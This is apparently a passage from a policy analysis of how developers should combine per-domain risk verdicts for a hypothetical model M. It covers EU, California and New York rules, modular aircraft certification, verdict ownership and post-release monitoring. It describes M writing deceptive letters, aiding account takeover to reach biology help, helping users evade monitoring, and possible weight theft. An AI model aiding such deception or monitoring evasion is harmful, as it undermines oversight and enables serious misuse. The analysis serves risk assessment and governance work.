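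Appendix 1 of the Code does mention interactions. The features it lists that can make a risk systemic include "compounding or cascading", where one risk can trigger others. The glossary defines a source of risk as a factor that may cause harm "alone or in combination with other factors", and the appendix lists deception, hacking, evasion of human oversight and vulnerability to theft among the sources. Together, these would cover most of M's pathways.

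However, Measure 2.1 requires signatories to examine these features and sources when they look for risks beyond the four. Those four are listed automatically, so the prompts to consider combinations apply least clearly to the biology risk that matters most for M. Other provisions partly fill the gap. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in each scenario could, and check whether anyone can get around the safeguards. If the company has written a scenario in which the attacker uses M's letters, these duties cover it.

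Under the Code's definitions, M's deceptive letters and its help with the login checks are best treated as biology risks, so the biology team must assess them itself. Harmful manipulation means targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", which leaves out a laboratory employee, and cyber offence means large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The weapons category, however, includes lowering the barriers to acquiring a weapon.

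The Commission's separate guidelines of July 2025 mainly cover which companies and models have these duties and don't explain how to judge overall risk. Company frameworks offer little more guidance, though Anthropic's Risk Reports, which total risk across models, come closest to providing it. CSET points out that companies choose their own acceptable level of risk but must do so in advance. It adds that they need to publish only summaries, and only in limited circumstances. The AI Office, the EU body that receives the full reports, can therefore see how a company justified its overall verdict, but the public often can't.

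### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they set and use thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines that risk by its outcome, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's control.

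M's account takeover would fit this definition because it ends with expert help on a biological weapon, whichever abilities M used to get into the account. But a developer doesn't have to find that the overall risk is acceptable. It could probably comply by publishing and following a framework that judges each domain separately.

New York's legislature went further when it first passed the RAISE Act in 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which is a test of the whole release. Later amendments brought the law, which takes effect in January 2027, much closer to California's approach of published frameworks and incident reports. The European regime is the most explicit of the three about an overall verdict, but none of them specifies how a company should combine its results.

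### Certifying aircraft from approved parts

Aviation regulators traditionally approved software only as part of a whole aircraft. This became awkward as manufacturers adopted integrated modular avionics, in which many functions that once had their own computers now share computers. Reapproving everything after each change would be slow, but approving parts separately raises the same question as M's domain verdicts.

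In his NASA report *Modular Certification* (2002), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed that each part of an aircraft come with guarantees about its own behaviour and the assumptions on which those guarantees depend. Whoever puts the parts together must then "discharge" every assumption by showing that it follows from another part's guarantee or from an established fact about the aircraft.

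Suppose a braking program is guaranteed to stop an aircraft within a certain distance if it receives a wheel-speed reading every 10 milliseconds, but the network is only guaranteed to deliver one every 20 milliseconds. Both may have passed every test, but the integrator can't approve the combination. With Mars Polar Lander, no such mismatch appeared in writing, because the requirement to ignore early sensor data had been left out of the software specification.

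Rushby also considered what happens when a part fails. An assumption that holds in normal operation may become false when a neighbouring part breaks, so each part must also fail in a controlled way. This depends on partitioning, in which the shared computer gives each function its own memory and share of processing time, so that a fault in one can't corrupt another. The industry's 2005 guidance, DO-297, separates the supplier's role from the integrator's and lets regulators accept modules and applications in stages, but the complete installation still needs approval at the end.

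M's biology safety case could state its assumption in the same way, for instance that M makes an account takeover at most 1.5 times more likely to succeed. The cyber and manipulation passes together allow almost 9x, so they don't establish the assumption, even though every report is correct. The measured figures don't support it either, since they give 4x. The company could redesign the safeguards to need a weaker assumption, for example by requiring a physical security key that a thief can't get by stealing a password.

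An integrator would also notice circular arguments. If M's vetting staff, account reviewers and filter designers all rely on one another, each group's assumptions match another group's guarantees, but no evidence supports the circle. Rushby's method allows some circular reasoning under strict timing conditions, but M's teams haven't met any such conditions.

Nobody can partition M's abilities, so the comparison fails on that point. A company can still partition the safeguards by running the filter and the monitor on different models, keeping the login system separate from the vetting records, and ensuring that one stolen password doesn't open both.

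Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (2026) proposes software that would do some of this checking automatically. Each safety claim becomes a record of the property, a description, the measure, the result, the evidence and the context in which the claim holds. As engineers combine data, models and tools, the software combines the claims and blocks any release that breaks a preset policy. Zhao doesn't apply this to risk domains, but the format would suit them. The context of M's biology claim could read "attackers work without M's help", and anyone who compared it with the cyber record could then see the gap.

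The rule for combining claims is the weak point. In Zhao's example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, and the pair receives the lower score, 0.6. This is the worst-domain rule again, and it is conservative, as Zhao calls it, only in some systems. If the pair is right only when both models are, and they fail on different inputs, its score is 0.4. Zhao allows for other rules, so a company could substitute a better one. Software of this kind can find a listed assumption that nobody has shown to hold, but it can't detect that an assumption is missing from the list.

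### Who owns the verdict

A company can satisfy the European Code's rules on responsibility with four roles. A board committee oversees the work, and executives such as the head of research manage the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors the process and cannot also run research or products. An internal auditor checks it all. The executives who manage the risks can delegate to managers of "specific research domains". The cyber manager and the biology manager could then both do their jobs without either covering M's takeover.

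The independent executive is the best candidate to be responsible for the overall verdict, because that person sees every domain and doesn't have to get M to market. But the executive also needs the power to order a joint test and delay the release. Without that power, the verdict would be like the feedback before the Hugging Face attack, which didn't reach anyone who acted on it.

No one person can be an expert in biology, hacking and deception, but the named owner of the overall verdict doesn't need to be, just as an aircraft integrator doesn't repeat the brake tests. The owner compares what each team assumed with what the others showed, and finds someone who can supply whatever is missing. A committee can help, but it shouldn't replace the owner, because each domain leader on it may end up vouching for only one part.

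### What the record should contain

Under the Code, a company's report to the AI Office must justify the decision to release a model, explain the safety margin, and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The company must also keep track of key decisions. A record that would let an outsider check M's overall verdict needs more detail:

- Every pathway the analysts considered, including those they dropped, with the reasons.
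- For each domain, whether the model passed by lacking the ability or because of safeguards, what the team assumed about other domains, and who discharged each assumption with what evidence.
- The rule for combining results and the overall limit, with the date on which the company fixed them. That date should be earlier than the first test result.
- The combined result with its range of error, and any disagreement among the people who reviewed it.
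- Events that would reopen the verdict, described precisely enough for someone to notice them. One might be that vetting staff approve more than 1 in 20 false applications written by M's newest version.

On the figures so far, M's committee can't record that the takeover is within the 3x limit, because the chance that it exceeds the limit is about 75%. Instead of refusing release, the committee could release M with only the standard filter. There would then be no specially approved accounts to obtain by fraud or to steal, which would remove both the false application and the takeover as pathways. Legitimate laboratories would lose a useful tool until the company improved its vetting and login checks. The company would still need to stop programs from rewording a blocked question thousands of times, and to determine whether thieves could use M to copy its weights. The verdict therefore applies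 to a particular release plan, which the record should state exactly.

### Verdicts in name only

An overall verdict is informative only if some result could have changed it. A reviewer can test this by asking the person who signed it to describe a model that would pass every domain and still fail overall. If the signatory can't, the overall verdict only restates the domain verdicts.

There are other clues in the documents. The justification may summarise each domain in turn and conclude with a "therefore", as Meta's report on Muse Spark 1.1 did. It may have the same date as the last domain report, which leaves no time for joint work. It may dismiss a pathway because the model is "below threshold" in cyber, when the question was whether cyber skill below the threshold is enough for that pathway. The conditions for reopening it may be too general ("if capabilities change materially") for anyone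 to know when they have been met. A numerical score is no safeguard if the company chose the scale after seeing the results. With M's figures, measuring only the uplift above 1x gives 1/2 + 1/2, which is exactly the limit.

### Relying on monitoring after release

Some developers might prefer to release M with its existing safeguards and monitor its use. Joint tests before release are slow and cover few pathways, while users will find combinations that no analyst imagined. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model within hours. For harms that are frequent, visible and reversible, such as small frauds, monitoring may well give better information per dollar than any trial.

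It works much less well for rare disasters. The residual risk given earlier was 0.02 disasters a year if the biology report is right and 0.1 if M's other skills have weakened the safeguards. The chance of a first year without a disaster is about 98% in the first case and 90% in the second, so the company would learn almost nothing from such a year about which figure is true.

Breaches of the safeguards are more common than disasters and so more informative. With 20 attempts a year, the chance of at least one successful breach is 18% if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and 64% if each has a 5% chance. But the company would count only the breaches it caught, and the ones that matter are those that get past its reviewers. M also helps people evade monitoring, and monitoring stops altogether if someone steals the weights.

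The European Code requires a full assessment before release and monitoring afterwards. Unless a model is similar to one already judged safe, the company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Those evaluators could run joint tests that the company didn't have time to run.

A joint assessment also shows monitoring staff what to look for. An application for an approved account, a login from a new device and a long series of reworded questions would each look ordinary to the team that saw it. Staff have a reason to connect them only if someone has already worked out the pathway that links them.
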